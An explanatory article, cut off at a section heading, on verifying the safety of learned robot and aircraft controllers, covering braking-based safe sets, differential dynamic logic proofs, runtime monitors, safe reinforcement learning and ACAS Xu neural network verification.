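# Verified control and safety assurance for learned robots and other embodied AI

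## What safety and predictability mean for a robot that learns

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that acts on the physical world through a machine, such as a robot arm, car, aircraft or humanoid. Safety assurance means showing that such a machine will not hurt people or damage things, using evidence that an outsider can check. For decades the two fields had little to do with each other, because most robots repeated one fixed motion behind a fence, as most still do. Around 5 million single-purpose industrial robots are in use, according to *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026). Humanoids, which their makers intend for work among people, are far fewer, but shipments are projected to grow from about 2,500 in 2024 to about 82,000 in 2026.

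A robot's controller is the software that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Engineers used to write it themselves, but they increasingly train it on recorded demonstrations or by trial and error in simulation. Training produces a neural network with millions or billions of numerical weights, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. A robot's bad motion can break a wrist before anyone reaches the stop button, whereas a person can usually catch a chatbot's bad answer before it does damage. Much of the evidence that a robot is safe therefore has to exist before it moves.

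### From a taught path to a trained policy

OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter in the US workplace-safety agency's manual for its inspectors, describes the older kind of robot. A trained worker uses a teach pendant, a hand-held control box, to lead the arm through its task at no more than 250 mm per second, and the controller then replays the path. The arm's movements are predictable as long as the workpiece and the surroundings stay the same, though OSHA adds that complex programs contain infrequent movements that workers may not expect.

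Nobody has to understand the program to make this arrangement safe. The safety engineer needs to know how far the arm can reach, and then keeps people out of that space while the power is on, with fixed fences, gates whose opening stops the robot, and sensors that detect a person. If no one is within reach, the arm hits no one, whatever the program does. (A thrown workpiece is another matter, and OSHA lists that hazard separately.)

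People sometimes have to go inside a robot's safety fence, where it no longer protects them. Studies in Sweden and Japan, cited by OSHA, found that many robot accidents happen during installation, programming, testing and maintenance rather than normal operation. In one case, a technician cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor sent the signal to resume, and the arm struck him. OSHA's *Robotics* page lists a December 1984 government notice about a worker who entered a robot's working range to do maintenance and was pinned against a steel safety pole. Fences also don't work for robots that have to be within reach of people, such as one that hands somebody a cup of coffee.

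More flexible classical robots divide the work among modules. One finds the objects in the camera image, a second plans the steps, and a third computes the trajectory. Engineers design and test each module separately. When something goes wrong, they can check the first module's output and whether the second module's plan was sensible given that output.

A trained policy replaces some or all of this. A policy is the function that turns what the robot senses into its next action. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, writes it as a probability distribution:

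p(a_{t+1:t+k} | o_t, l)

Here o_t is the current observation (camera images and the robot's joint positions), l is an optional instruction in words, and a_{t+1:t+k} is the sequence of the next k actions. The output is a distribution, so a robot that samples from it may move differently each time it faces the same scene. In a policy trained by imitation, a high probability means that an action resembles what the human demonstrators did in similar scenes, not that it is safe. The central formal claim of Barak Or's *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) is that a high probability under the model does not imply that an action should be authorised.

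A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is the most general policy of this kind. Developers fine-tune a large network that already relates images to text so that it maps images and an instruction directly to robot motions. The π0 family, for example, joins such a network to a smaller "action expert" that produces short chunks of continuous motion. According to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), π0.5 is still a common base for fine-tuning more than a year after its release. A robot controlled by a VLA can take instructions in ordinary language and cope with objects that were not in its robot training data. However, *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which reports experiments on a real UR5 arm, points out that a VLA lacks intermediate steps that developers can inspect. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) adds that a VLA has no representation of what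 its action will lead to and no way to decline to act.

Even the VLA may not be the last step. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model with no robot-specific fine-tuning for the test, chose the motion targets for simulated robot arms. It completed 22.48% of 2,100 trials, more than any of the 40 publicly listed robot policies, the best of which completed 19.34%. Both the language model and the best robot policy therefore failed about four times in five. In the team's later tests on real hardware, unsafe actions damaged equipment.

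All of these policies run in a closed loop, in which each action changes the physical system and therefore what the controller senses next. This gives the robot a chance to correct itself, but a small error can also lead it into a situation its training never covered, where its next action is likely to be worse. In one of the simulated episodes, Astra knocked over a tower while reaching for the next block to put on it.

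A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system meets and those it was trained or tested on. Even modest shifts can greatly reduce a robot's success rate. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a VLA succeeded in 96.75% of trials on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks, but in only 80.03% on 10,030 altered versions of those tasks from a test suite introduced in *LIBERO-Plus* (2025). Success was 94.92% under new lighting, but 65.67% when the camera was moved and 60.77% when the arm started from a different pose. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) changed hardware settings one at a time, and eight models had a pooled success rate of 44.8% when the camera was displaced at the third level of severity. These are failures to finish a task in simulation, and most would injure nobody. Still, cameras are often knocked out of place in workshops, and people would not expect that to cause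 such a large drop in performance.

### Three kinds of safety

More outcomes also count as harm once a robot works outside a safety cage. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide safety into three parts in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*.

Action safety concerns the motion itself, so the arm must not collide with anything, exceed its joint limits or press too hard. Decision safety concerns whether the act makes sense in context. For example, a robot must not place a soft toy on a hot stove, however gently and accurately. Human-centred safety concerns whether the people around a robot find it predictable and understandable, and trust it the right amount, over a long period. Suppose an arm regularly sweeps past a worker's head with what its designers have calculated to be ample clearance. The worker may still jump back into something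 else, or get so used to the arm that she stops looking.

A mechanism built for one kind can miss the others completely. A filter that checks only for collisions would let a robot hand someone a knife, because the motion is slow and smooth. A language model that reviews the robot's plan might flag the knife, but it runs too slowly to stop a collision. Kim and colleagues therefore argue for several separate safeguards around the policy, though one can accept the taxonomy without accepting this design.

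The three kinds differ a great deal in how precisely anyone can write them down. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must always or never do. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, illustrate one with an office robot. It must never be in the conference room while the room is busy, which in temporal logic (ordinary logic plus operators for time) reads

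□(C_busy ⇒ ¬C)

where □ means "at every moment from now on", C_busy means that the room is occupied and C that the robot is in it. Other operators express that the robot must eventually visit the break room, or keep returning to two offices for ever. A computer can check any recorded run against such a formula.

Action safety is easy to specify in this form because distances, speeds and forces are numbers. Writing the stove rule the same way requires defining "soft toy" and "hot" in terms of camera pixels. In practice, another trained network supplies those labels and makes its own mistakes. The list of rules also has no obvious end. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a research laboratory for the safety of physical AI, consider it an open problem to define safe behaviour for a robot in a kitchen with a child, because there are too many possible scenarios to enumerate. For human-centred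 safety, the criterion is partly what people feel, which varies from person to person and changes with habit.

Research has mostly focused on the kinds of safety that can be expressed in formulas. Sárosi's *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025) reviews 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and finds that most concern physical safety, while fewer address security, standards or social questions.

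### Safe, reliable, predictable, deterministic

These four words name different properties, although people use them almost interchangeably when they talk about robots. A robot can easily have one property without another, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

A system is reliable if it does what its designers intended nearly every time, and safe if it does not cause harm. In a column for Communications of the ACM, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson illustrates the difference with a gun, which is reliable and safe when fired in an empty desert, but just as reliable and no longer safe when fired in a crowded mall. Similarly, the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial reference software was safe in that launcher, but its reuse in Ariane 5 led to an explosion. A system can also be safe but unreliable. A household robot that freezes whenever a person comes near would be a terrible helper,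 but it might be quite safe. Freezing would not be safe for an aircraft, or for a robot holding a pan of hot oil over someone's feet.

Reliability still matters, because robots act so often. Rachman and colleagues consider a machine that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time, which means 100 mistakes a day. Getting down to one mistake a day would require 99.99% reliability, and one a year would require about 99.99997%. If mistakes are independent, a robot that is 99% reliable on each movement would complete a fifty-movement chore without a mistake only about 60% of the time. These percentages don't measure safety, because how many of the 100 daily mistakes matter depends on where the robot is and what it is holding.

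Predictability depends on who is doing the predicting. A nurse next to a robot needs to know roughly where its arm will be in the next second, while an engineer may need only a bound, for instance that the arm will never enter a certain region. A deterministic model gives exactly one behaviour for each initial state and sequence of inputs, which is less useful than it sounds. A neural network with frozen weights and no random sampling is deterministic in principle, so the same image always gives the same motion. But no bystander can compute that motion, and the robot will hardly ever receive the same image twice. Chaotic physical systems can also be deterministic yet hard to predict, because tiny differences at the start grow until forecasts fail. *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (2016) accordingly treats determinism and predictability as distinct issues, the first of which does not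 imply the second. Conversely, a policy that samples its actions at random can be predictable in the one respect a bystander cares about, if another part of the machine reliably holds it to a limit.

### A safe set in numbers

Such a limit needs more care than "do not touch the obstacle". Take a mobile robot that travels at 2 m/s, chooses a new action every 0.1 s and brakes at 4 m/s². Something may appear ahead just after it has committed itself to an action, and then it rolls on at full speed for 0.1 s:

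2 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.2 m

After that it brakes. The distance a body needs to stop is its speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration:

(2 m/s)² / (2 × 4 m/s²) = 0.5 m

The robot therefore needs 0.7 m to stop. If a pallet comes into view 0.6 m ahead at the wrong moment, the robot has not yet broken a rule against contact, but it will hit the pallet at about 0.9 m/s.

A safe set is a set of states, containing no harmful one, from which the controller can always keep the system inside the set. A state here is a pair, the gap d and the speed v, and the safe set consists of all pairs for which

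d ≥ 0.1·v + v²/8

with d in metres and v in metres per second. At 2 m/s that gives 0.7 m; at 1 m/s it gives 0.225 m, less than a third as much, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. From every state in the set the robot has at least one action, braking, that leaves it in the set. So a small program can supervise a policy that nobody understands: let the policy drive as it likes while its next action keeps the robot inside, and brake otherwise.

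A similar example in Or adds a safety margin. A warehouse robot moving at 1.2 m/s, with a delay of 0.25 s, a braking deceleration of 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m, needs 0.95 m of clearance. If its view is blocked and its sensors can confirm only 0.8 m, the system should refuse the motion, even if the policy proposes it with high confidence and the path happens to be free.

Safety is harder to specify for manipulation than for driving. For a vehicle, all contact can be counted as unsafe, but an arm that wipes a table or helps someone out of a chair has to make contact to do its job. A safety specification for the arm therefore has to distinguish safe contact from unsafe contact, and no formula as short as the one above can do that.

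### Four kinds of evidence

Developers and regulators have four ways of supporting the claim that a learned robot is safe.

- A proof before deployment covers every case in a mathematical model of the system, including cases nobody would think to test, and covers nothing that the model leaves out.
- An override during operation can stop a bad action from a controller that nobody understands, but only for hazards that someone defined in advance and that the sensors pick up in time.
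- A statistical record shows how often harm occurred in real use, and cannot exclude rare events or vouch for new software or a new place.
- Conformity with a standard shows that the maker dealt with an agreed list of hazards in an agreed way, and cannot show that the list suits a new kind of machine.

It takes a long record to show that injuries are rare. As a rule of thumb, after n independent trials without an injury, the true injury rate could still be as high as 3/n per trial at 95% confidence. The robot that makes 10,000 movements a day would complete a million in a hundred days. Even if none of them caused an injury, the true rate could still be as high as about eleven injuries a year. Testing in advance has a related limit. Manganaris and colleagues distinguish verification, which tries to prove that a system meets its specification in every execution, from falsification, which searches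 for an input that makes the system violate it. Falsification is good at finding faults, but failing to find one does not show that the system meets its specification on inputs the search did not try.

That seems to favour proof, but Leveson makes the strongest objection to it in her Communications of the ACM column. She writes that in nearly 40 years and hundreds of software-related accidents, she has seen none in which programmers wrongly implemented requirements that were correct, complete and safe. She argues that the requirements were at fault, and that formal verification would have prevented none of the accidents because it shows only that two formal models agree. Her evidence comes largely from software that people wrote to a set of requirements. A trained policy has demonstrations or a reward signal instead of most requirements, so controller misbehaviour could well cause a larger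 share of accidents, which would make proofs more useful. Her point about requirements still applies, because someone has to choose what to prove.

The computer scientist Edward Lee observes in *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* that any definitive statement about a system, such as that it is stable or safe, is really a statement about a model of it. How much this matters depends on how faithful the model is. Chips match their logical models billions of times a second for years, so a proof about a program usually carries over to the computer that runs it. Floors, tyres and people match their models less reliably. The 0.7 m above is correct for a robot that brakes at 4 m/s² towards something that stands still. On a wet floor that halves the braking, the robot needs 1.2 m. If a person walks towards it at 1.5 m/s on a dry floor, she covers 0.9 m in the 0.6 s it takes to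 stop, so the gap has to be 1.6 m. An engineer can include weaker braking and moving people in the model and prove a more cautious rule, but the robot will be slower, and the new rule will still depend on assumptions about how slippery the floor can get and how fast people walk.

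## A ground vehicle whose safety limits are proved

The braking rule above can limit a policy that nobody understands, but the calculation behind it covers only a robot that drives straight at a steady speed. Real robots steer, speed up and make a new decision several times a second for hours. Researchers have proved similar rules for vehicles that do all this, using a computer to check each step of the proof, and have then used those rules to limit neural networks. The proof covers only the limits, so engineers can retrain or replace the network without redoing it.

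### Programs that contain physics

A proof about a robot's software alone would not be worth much, because whether a command causes a collision depends on how the robot moves afterwards. Differential dynamic logic, or dL, deals with both at once. It describes a system as a hybrid program, which looks like an ordinary computer program except that a differential equation can serve as one of its lines. Here is a simple robot with speed v at distance d from an obstacle:

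( (a := −b ∪ (?safe; a := A)); t := 0; {d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T} )*

The sign := sets a variable, and ∪ means the program may take either branch. The robot can always brake with deceleration b, but it can accelerate at A only if the test ?safe passes. The part in curly brackets describes the motion, in which the distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate a for at most T seconds. The star means everything repeats any number of times.

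Nothing in the program determines which branch the robot takes. A hand-written controller, a trained network and a coin toss would each produce some of the runs that the program allows, so a theorem about all runs covers all three. It has the form

start → [robot] d > 0

where the square brackets mean "after every run of". If the start condition holds, then the robot has not collided after any run of the model.

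In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) proved a theorem of this form for a robot that drives along arcs among stationary obstacles. They left acceleration, braking and reaction time as symbols, so the result holds for all their values. They used the prover KeYmaera. Its successor, KeYmaera X, lets a person guide the proof while a core of about 2,000 lines of code checks each step, so a mistake elsewhere in the software should not produce a false theorem.

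### The condition for speeding up

The theorem depends on choosing the right condition for "safe". Suppose the robot accelerates at A and cannot change its mind for T seconds. It covers vT + AT²/2 in that time and reaches a speed of v + AT, from which it still has to brake. It may therefore accelerate only if

d > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b)

For a robot with v = 2 m/s, A = 2 m/s², T = 0.1 s and b = 4 m/s², this comes to

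0.2 m + 0.01 m + (2.2 m/s)²/(8 m/s²) = 0.815 m

or about 0.82 m. The same robot needed 0.7 m when it merely held its speed for that tenth of a second.

To show that the rule works for any number of cycles, the proof uses an invariant, a fact that holds at the start and that every cycle preserves. Here the invariant is that the robot has room to stop, d > v²/(2b). If the robot brakes for t seconds, the gap shrinks by vt − bt²/2, and the distance it needs to stop shrinks by the same amount. If it accelerates, the condition guarantees that the gap is still more than (v + AT)²/(2b) at the end of the cycle. In both cases, the robot starts the next cycle with room to stop.

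Curves make the algebra harder. Mitsch and colleagues simplified it by measuring distance along each of the floor plan's two axes and using the larger value, which effectively replaces a circular safety zone with a square one. This wastes some space, because an obstacle exactly on the diagonal has to be 1.15 m away instead of 0.82 m.

Moving obstacles again require more space (about 1.8 m if a person walks towards the accelerating robot at 1.5 m/s), and the theorem for them is weaker. Mitsch and colleagues could prove only what they call passive safety, which means that the robot is standing still if a collision happens. A robot that stops suddenly in front of a cyclist can still satisfy this property. They also proved a stronger property, which leaves the other party enough room to react and brake, but they had to assume a maximum reaction time and a minimum braking capability for everyone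 the robot might meet.

People found these conditions by hand. *CESAR* (2023) describes a way to compute them. For a train on a track, the method returns the same pattern, in which braking is always allowed and acceleration is allowed only while the end of the line is far enough away. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) prompts a language model to describe a safe strategy in words, to be translated later into formal constraints. A bad suggestion does no harm beyond wasting time, as long as a prover checks the result.

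### From the proof to a monitor

ModelPlex, a part of KeYmaera X, turns a proved model into a runtime monitor and proves that the monitor is correct. One of the monitor's two versions, the controller monitor, compares the state before and after a decision and returns true if the model allows that decision. In the example, if the policy chooses full acceleration at a gap of 0.9 m, the monitor returns true and the vehicle accelerates. At 0.75 m the monitor returns false, and a fallback such as braking takes over. The proof has already handled the difficult reasoning, so the robot's computer only has to evaluate a few arithmetic comparisons. Mitsch points out in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that the monitors therefore need little enough computation to be used during training as well.

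A model monitor also checks whether the robot's motion matches the physics in the model. In the model, a robot braking from 2 m/s slows to 1.6 m/s after 0.1 s. If a wet floor halves the braking, the real robot is still moving at 1.8 m/s, and the monitor returns false because the motion doesn't fit the model's differential equation. This alarm is useful but can come too late, because the monitor can't detect the weak brakes until the robot uses them, and by then the robot may not have the extra half metre it needs to stop.

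### Learning with only the permitted actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) uses both monitors to restrict reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a policy by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Before each action, the algorithm checks whether the last movement fitted the model. If it did, the learner may choose only actions that the controller monitor permits; otherwise, it may choose any action. The algorithm lifts the restriction after a mismatch because the proof that the permitted actions are safe relies on the model, so the proof no longer applies.

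They proved that the learner never enters an unsafe state, even during training, provided the model describes the environment accurately. They then tested the method on a simulated car that follows another along a straight line and can speed up, brake or hold its relative speed. In one experiment, the simulation matched the model. In another, it had a 5% chance of moving the cars two units closer together, which the model did not allow for. The table gives the results for 12,848 starting positions after 100,000 training steps.

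| Simulation | Learner | Crashed | Lost the car ahead | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the model | With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Matches the model | Without monitors | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Has unmodelled jumps | With monitors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Has unmodelled jumps | Without monitors | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

So a wrong model led to five crashes, and to three and seven after shorter training. Fulton and Platzer attribute all of these crashes to the injected jumps. They also tried rewarding the learner for returning to states the model describes. This made little difference when jumps were rare, but reduced crashes from 41 to 34 at the highest level of disturbance.

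These figures are less impressive than they look. A learner that still crashes from 82% of starting positions after 100,000 steps is a weak baseline. The monitored policy fell too far behind the car ahead from 96% of starting positions. The proof rules out collisions but not falling behind, so the policy was safe but useless as cruise control. The test of model error was also fairly mild, because the physics matched the model except for occasional jumps. Brakes that were always half as strong as the model assumed would have been a harder test.

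A more general drawback, according to Mitsch, is that such methods confine learning to actions already verified. To make the fallback intervene less often, he proposes adding the monitor's safety margin to the reward, so that the policy learns to stay away from the limit.

### An off-road vehicle outside its own proof

A US Army research centre has a self-driving version of the Polaris MRZR, a light off-road vehicle. Its ordinary controller steers along an arc towards a point on the planned path. This controller was usually limited to fairly low speeds, did not always follow complicated paths accurately, and felt "somewhat robotic" to its users. In *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues wanted a neural network that would drive faster and more accurately. They could train it aggressively without relying on it always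 being right, because a formally verified monitor would check each output and substitute a safe action where necessary.

"Safe" has an unusual meaning in this work. A state is safe if the vehicle can still reach the next waypoint with roughly the right position and heading. The model does not include obstacles, so a separate path planner, which the team did not verify, has to choose waypoints that keep the vehicle away from trees and people.

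The team proved in KeYmaera X that a safe action taken in a safe state leads to another safe state, and that in every safe state the vehicle either has arrived or has a safe action available. The proof took several person-months and was, as far as they knew, the largest safety proof done in KeYmaera X. Their first attempt described the vehicle by position and velocity, and produced formulas that took hours even to try to simplify. They made progress only after describing the vehicle by the centres of its tightest left and right turns. The model still treats the vehicle as a single point on flat ground whose steering responds instantly.

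The network reached over 99% of randomly chosen feasible waypoints in a simple simulation. The real MRZR responded more slowly and less accurately than the simulated one, so the team retrained the network on a much more realistic simulation. The second network appeared to work well on the vehicle, but the evidence is anecdotal. The Army's evaluators reported that it kept closer to the planned path than the old controller and drove more like a student driver than a robot. They also said it sometimes accelerated too hard and did not feel sufficiently in control at high speed.

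The monitor worked in the simple simulation, whose vehicle resembled the one in the proof. Kopylov and colleagues could not use it on the real MRZR, which behaves too differently, so the proved limits did not constrain the network that drove it. They hoped to prove similar theorems for a model with several wheels, friction, delays and uneven ground, but thought it unlikely that they could do so with their manual approach.

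Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, measured how far a practical driving program departs from a proved model. He adapted an earlier ground-robot model to Autoware, an open-source driving system that people also use on real roads, and studied a conventional controller rather than a neural one. He proved safety and progress for the model in KeYmaera X, then checked recordings of drives, again only simulated, against the model's assumptions. The software reached its targets to within about 0.2 to 0.4 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed. An error of 0.4 m is half the gap in the acceleration example, so a safety rule for such a vehicle would need a generous margin.

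### Real numbers and rounded ones

Rounding is a smaller problem that would remain even if the model of the vehicle were perfect. The proofs in dL use exact real numbers, but a robot's computer rounds them. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) shows that this rounding can invalidate the guarantee of a valid proof.

Their example is a robot that can only move towards a wall or stand still. At distance p from the wall, it may choose any speed v for which Tv ≤ p, where T is the time until its next decision, so it never reaches the wall before then. This rule is provably safe in real arithmetic. But if the actual speed is always 0.001 m/s above the chosen one, a robot that has chosen to stand still creeps forward and closes a 10 cm gap in 100 seconds. Stopping earlier only postpones the collision. To avoid it, the robot has to be able to reverse, which means changing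 the design (or at least the model) rather than the safety margin.

The method of Teuber and colleagues starts by treating the problem as a game. A player called Demon chooses actions from the permitted set, and an opponent called Angel adds errors up to a fixed size δ. The permitted set is robust if Demon can always keep the system safe, whatever errors Angel adds. If the set passes, a verification tool checks the network on every input. For the robot at the wall, with f(p) as the network's chosen speed, it has to show that

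p − T(f(p) + ε) ≥ 0 for every p ≥ 0 and every error ε between −δ and δ

This proves in advance that the network never chooses a forbidden action, which is a stronger guarantee than a monitor gives. Finally, another tool generates code whose rounding errors stay below δ.

They applied the method to car-following networks with 256 nodes and over 12,000 parameters. One rule for permitted actions, which earlier work had proved safe, failed the robustness test because it let the car come so close to the one ahead that only braking at exactly full strength would prevent a crash. The team revised the rule and proved the new version safe, and the existing network satisfied it with errors of up to 1.0 in the commanded acceleration. Checking the network with these errors took 9.3 minutes, compared with about 2 minutes without them, and generating the code took another hour and a half.

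The failed rule matters more than the rounding error that exposed it. In the example of the robot at the wall, 32-bit code had a rounding error of about five millionths, much smaller than the errors of real brakes and sensors. But no brake delivers exactly full strength either. The same test covers any error with a known bound, whether it comes from a chip, a brake or a sensor, but it does not cover a vehicle that behaves quite unlike its model, as the MRZR did.

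Checking the network itself also limits the method to small networks whose inputs are a few numbers, such as distance and speed. That rules out VLAs, for which a runtime monitor is the more realistic option for now. Small networks still have serious uses, such as advising pilots whether to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. In its last case study, the team verified two such networks, each with 270 nodes, in 27 and 19 minutes. Both come from a larger family of networks that is unsafe when used as a whole.

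## ACAS Xu: proving properties of a trained collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu is a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft. Researchers used the networks in an early prototype as their main example when developing the methods for checking a small network on every possible input, and they proved many properties of those networks. Later work nevertheless found encounters in which an aircraft that follows the advice perfectly comes within 500 feet of another.

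### From a table to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS Xu computed the best advice for a huge number of situations and stored it in a lookup table. The table takes up more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 MB (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, *Reluplex*, 2017).

The advisory depends on seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The prototype distinguishes nine times and five previous advisories, and has a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers. It takes the other five quantities as inputs and scores each possible advisory: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn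 at 1.5° per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3° per second. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network also gives answers for all the inputs in between. Katz and colleagues wanted to rule out wrong answers over whole ranges of inputs, and wrote ten properties for the networks to satisfy. According to one of them, if an intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". As an input-output condition, this is

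1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960
⇒ the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest

Here ρ is the distance to the intruder in feet, and the speeds are in feet per second. The angles θ and ψ are the intruder's direction and heading, both in radians relative to the aircraft's own heading, so π means exactly opposite.

### Splitting on the hidden units

Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. If we fixed in advance which units are active (positive) and which are inactive, the network would be a linear function, and the standard simplex algorithm could find an input that violates the property or show that none exists. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of active and inactive, too many to check one by one.

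Reluplex, the algorithm introduced by Katz and colleagues, avoids trying most combinations of active and inactive units. It searches for a counterexample, at first letting a unit's output disagree with its input, and then repairs these disagreements one at a time. It splits the problem only after the same unit has needed several repairs, with one case where the unit is active and one where it is inactive. In each case it narrows the range of values that other units can take, which often settles whether they are active. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the units settled all the rest. If every case ends in a contradiction, the property holds.

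The head-on property held for all 42 networks to which it applies, and the proofs took just under eight hours altogether. Other properties were harder to prove. One, about distant and much slower intruders, took more than four days for 41 networks, and the algorithm ran out of time on the other four.

One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored option when a slow intruder is far away. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks, but the team later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. So the requirement needed correcting rather than the networks, much as Leveson would expect. Another counterexample revealed a real disagreement between a network and the table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining.

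### Bounds first, splits later

Newer tools start by computing bounds on the network's output and split only if the bounds are too loose. A network with two hidden units is enough to show how this works:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1

Its output y is the absolute value of x, so the true range is [0, 1]. Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, bounds each unit separately. Each unit's output lies in [0, 1], so the sum lies in [0, 2]. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows both units to be 1 at once, which can't happen.

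A single split on the sign of x gives the true range of y. If x ≥ 0, the second unit is zero and y = x, which lies in [0, 1]. If x ≤ 0, the first unit is zero and y = −x, which also lies in [0, 1].

Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. Linear bound propagation bounds each unit with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These upper bounds add up to exactly 1 because the x terms cancel. For the lower bounds, ReLU(x) ≥ ax and ReLU(−x) ≥ −bx for any slopes a and b between 0 and 1. Choosing a = b gives a lower bound of 0 on the sum, whereas a = 1 and b = 0 gives only −1, so optimising the slopes can tighten the bound.

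In larger networks even the best lines give somewhat loose bounds, so tools combine them with branch and bound. They split on a unit, compute new bounds for both halves, discard any half in which the bounds prove the property, and split the others again. α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN) uses this approach. Its α part optimises the bounds, and its β part carries the information from each split into them. It runs on graphics processors. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports that it took first place in the field's annual contest.

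No known method is fast on every network, because the problem is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues proved. It is easy to check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. Finding one can be as hard as 3-SAT, a classic problem about a list of clauses that each contain three statements. The task is to decide which statements are true so that every clause contains at least one true statement. Katz and colleagues turn any such problem into a network whose inputs are 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". "Not x" becomes 1 − x, and a clause with the statements q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

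1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

For each clause, the network computes a value that is 1 if at least one of the three literals is true and 0 if none is. It adds up these values for all n clauses, so its output can reach n only if the problem has a solution. The full construction also deals with inputs between 0 and 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. In the worst case, the number of splits doubles with each additional unit.

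### Good advice that comes too late

A network can satisfy the head-on property and the aircraft can still have a near mid-air collision, which for this system means passing within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. Two aircraft 1,800 feet apart that approach each other at a combined 1,940 feet per second will meet in 0.93 seconds. A strong turn moves an aircraft sideways by only about 22 feet in that time, so if both are at the same height, they will still pass within 500 feet of each other.

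Such properties are called open-loop because they concern one response to one set of inputs. Whether the aircraft avoid each other depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them, so it is a closed-loop question. Katz and colleagues left this question for future work.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that the closed loop was safe. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that turns immediately and exactly as advised, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Real encounters are more complicated, but a system should at least be safe under these conditions.

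They worked backwards from all possible near-collisions, which they divided into 1,267,200 groups of similar states. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under each of the five advisories. They then ran the networks on those earlier states and kept only those where the networks would have given that advisory. They repeated this until either no states were left or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (about 10 nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active. In the first case, the group is unreachable. In the second, there is a complete path from a harmless start to a near-collision.

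The researchers could not run the networks on infinitely many states, so they rounded positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5°. They then replayed each unsafe encounter with the original networks and no rounding. If the replay was safe, they used a finer grid.

The search usually found a real near-collision in less than a minute. In one, a fast intruder comes into range and the networks command a turn at once, but their aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. Extending the system's range might fix this. In a second, more worrying case, the aircraft is already moving away from the path of an intruder behind it, and the networks turn it back into that path. In a third, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the intruder's measured direction jumps from −π to π. Both values mean directly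 behind the aircraft, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

The team did obtain a proof for aircraft that fly at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof applies only to a version of the system that also rounds its inputs in flight. It checks the separation only once a second, so two aircraft closing at 2,200 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks, in less than half a second. Even this limited proof failed when the aircraft's speed was between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and the team found a near-collision with the original networks.

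Random testing would probably have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters at equal height, in batches of 1.5 million, and found an average of 17 near-collisions per batch. When the vertical separation was shrinking, the average was 0.07, so most batches would have contained none. They chose the starting states evenly from the whole operating range, so these figures do not estimate how often near-collisions would happen in real traffic. A system like this can also reduce total collisions while causing some that would not otherwise have happened.

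### Joining the network to the physics

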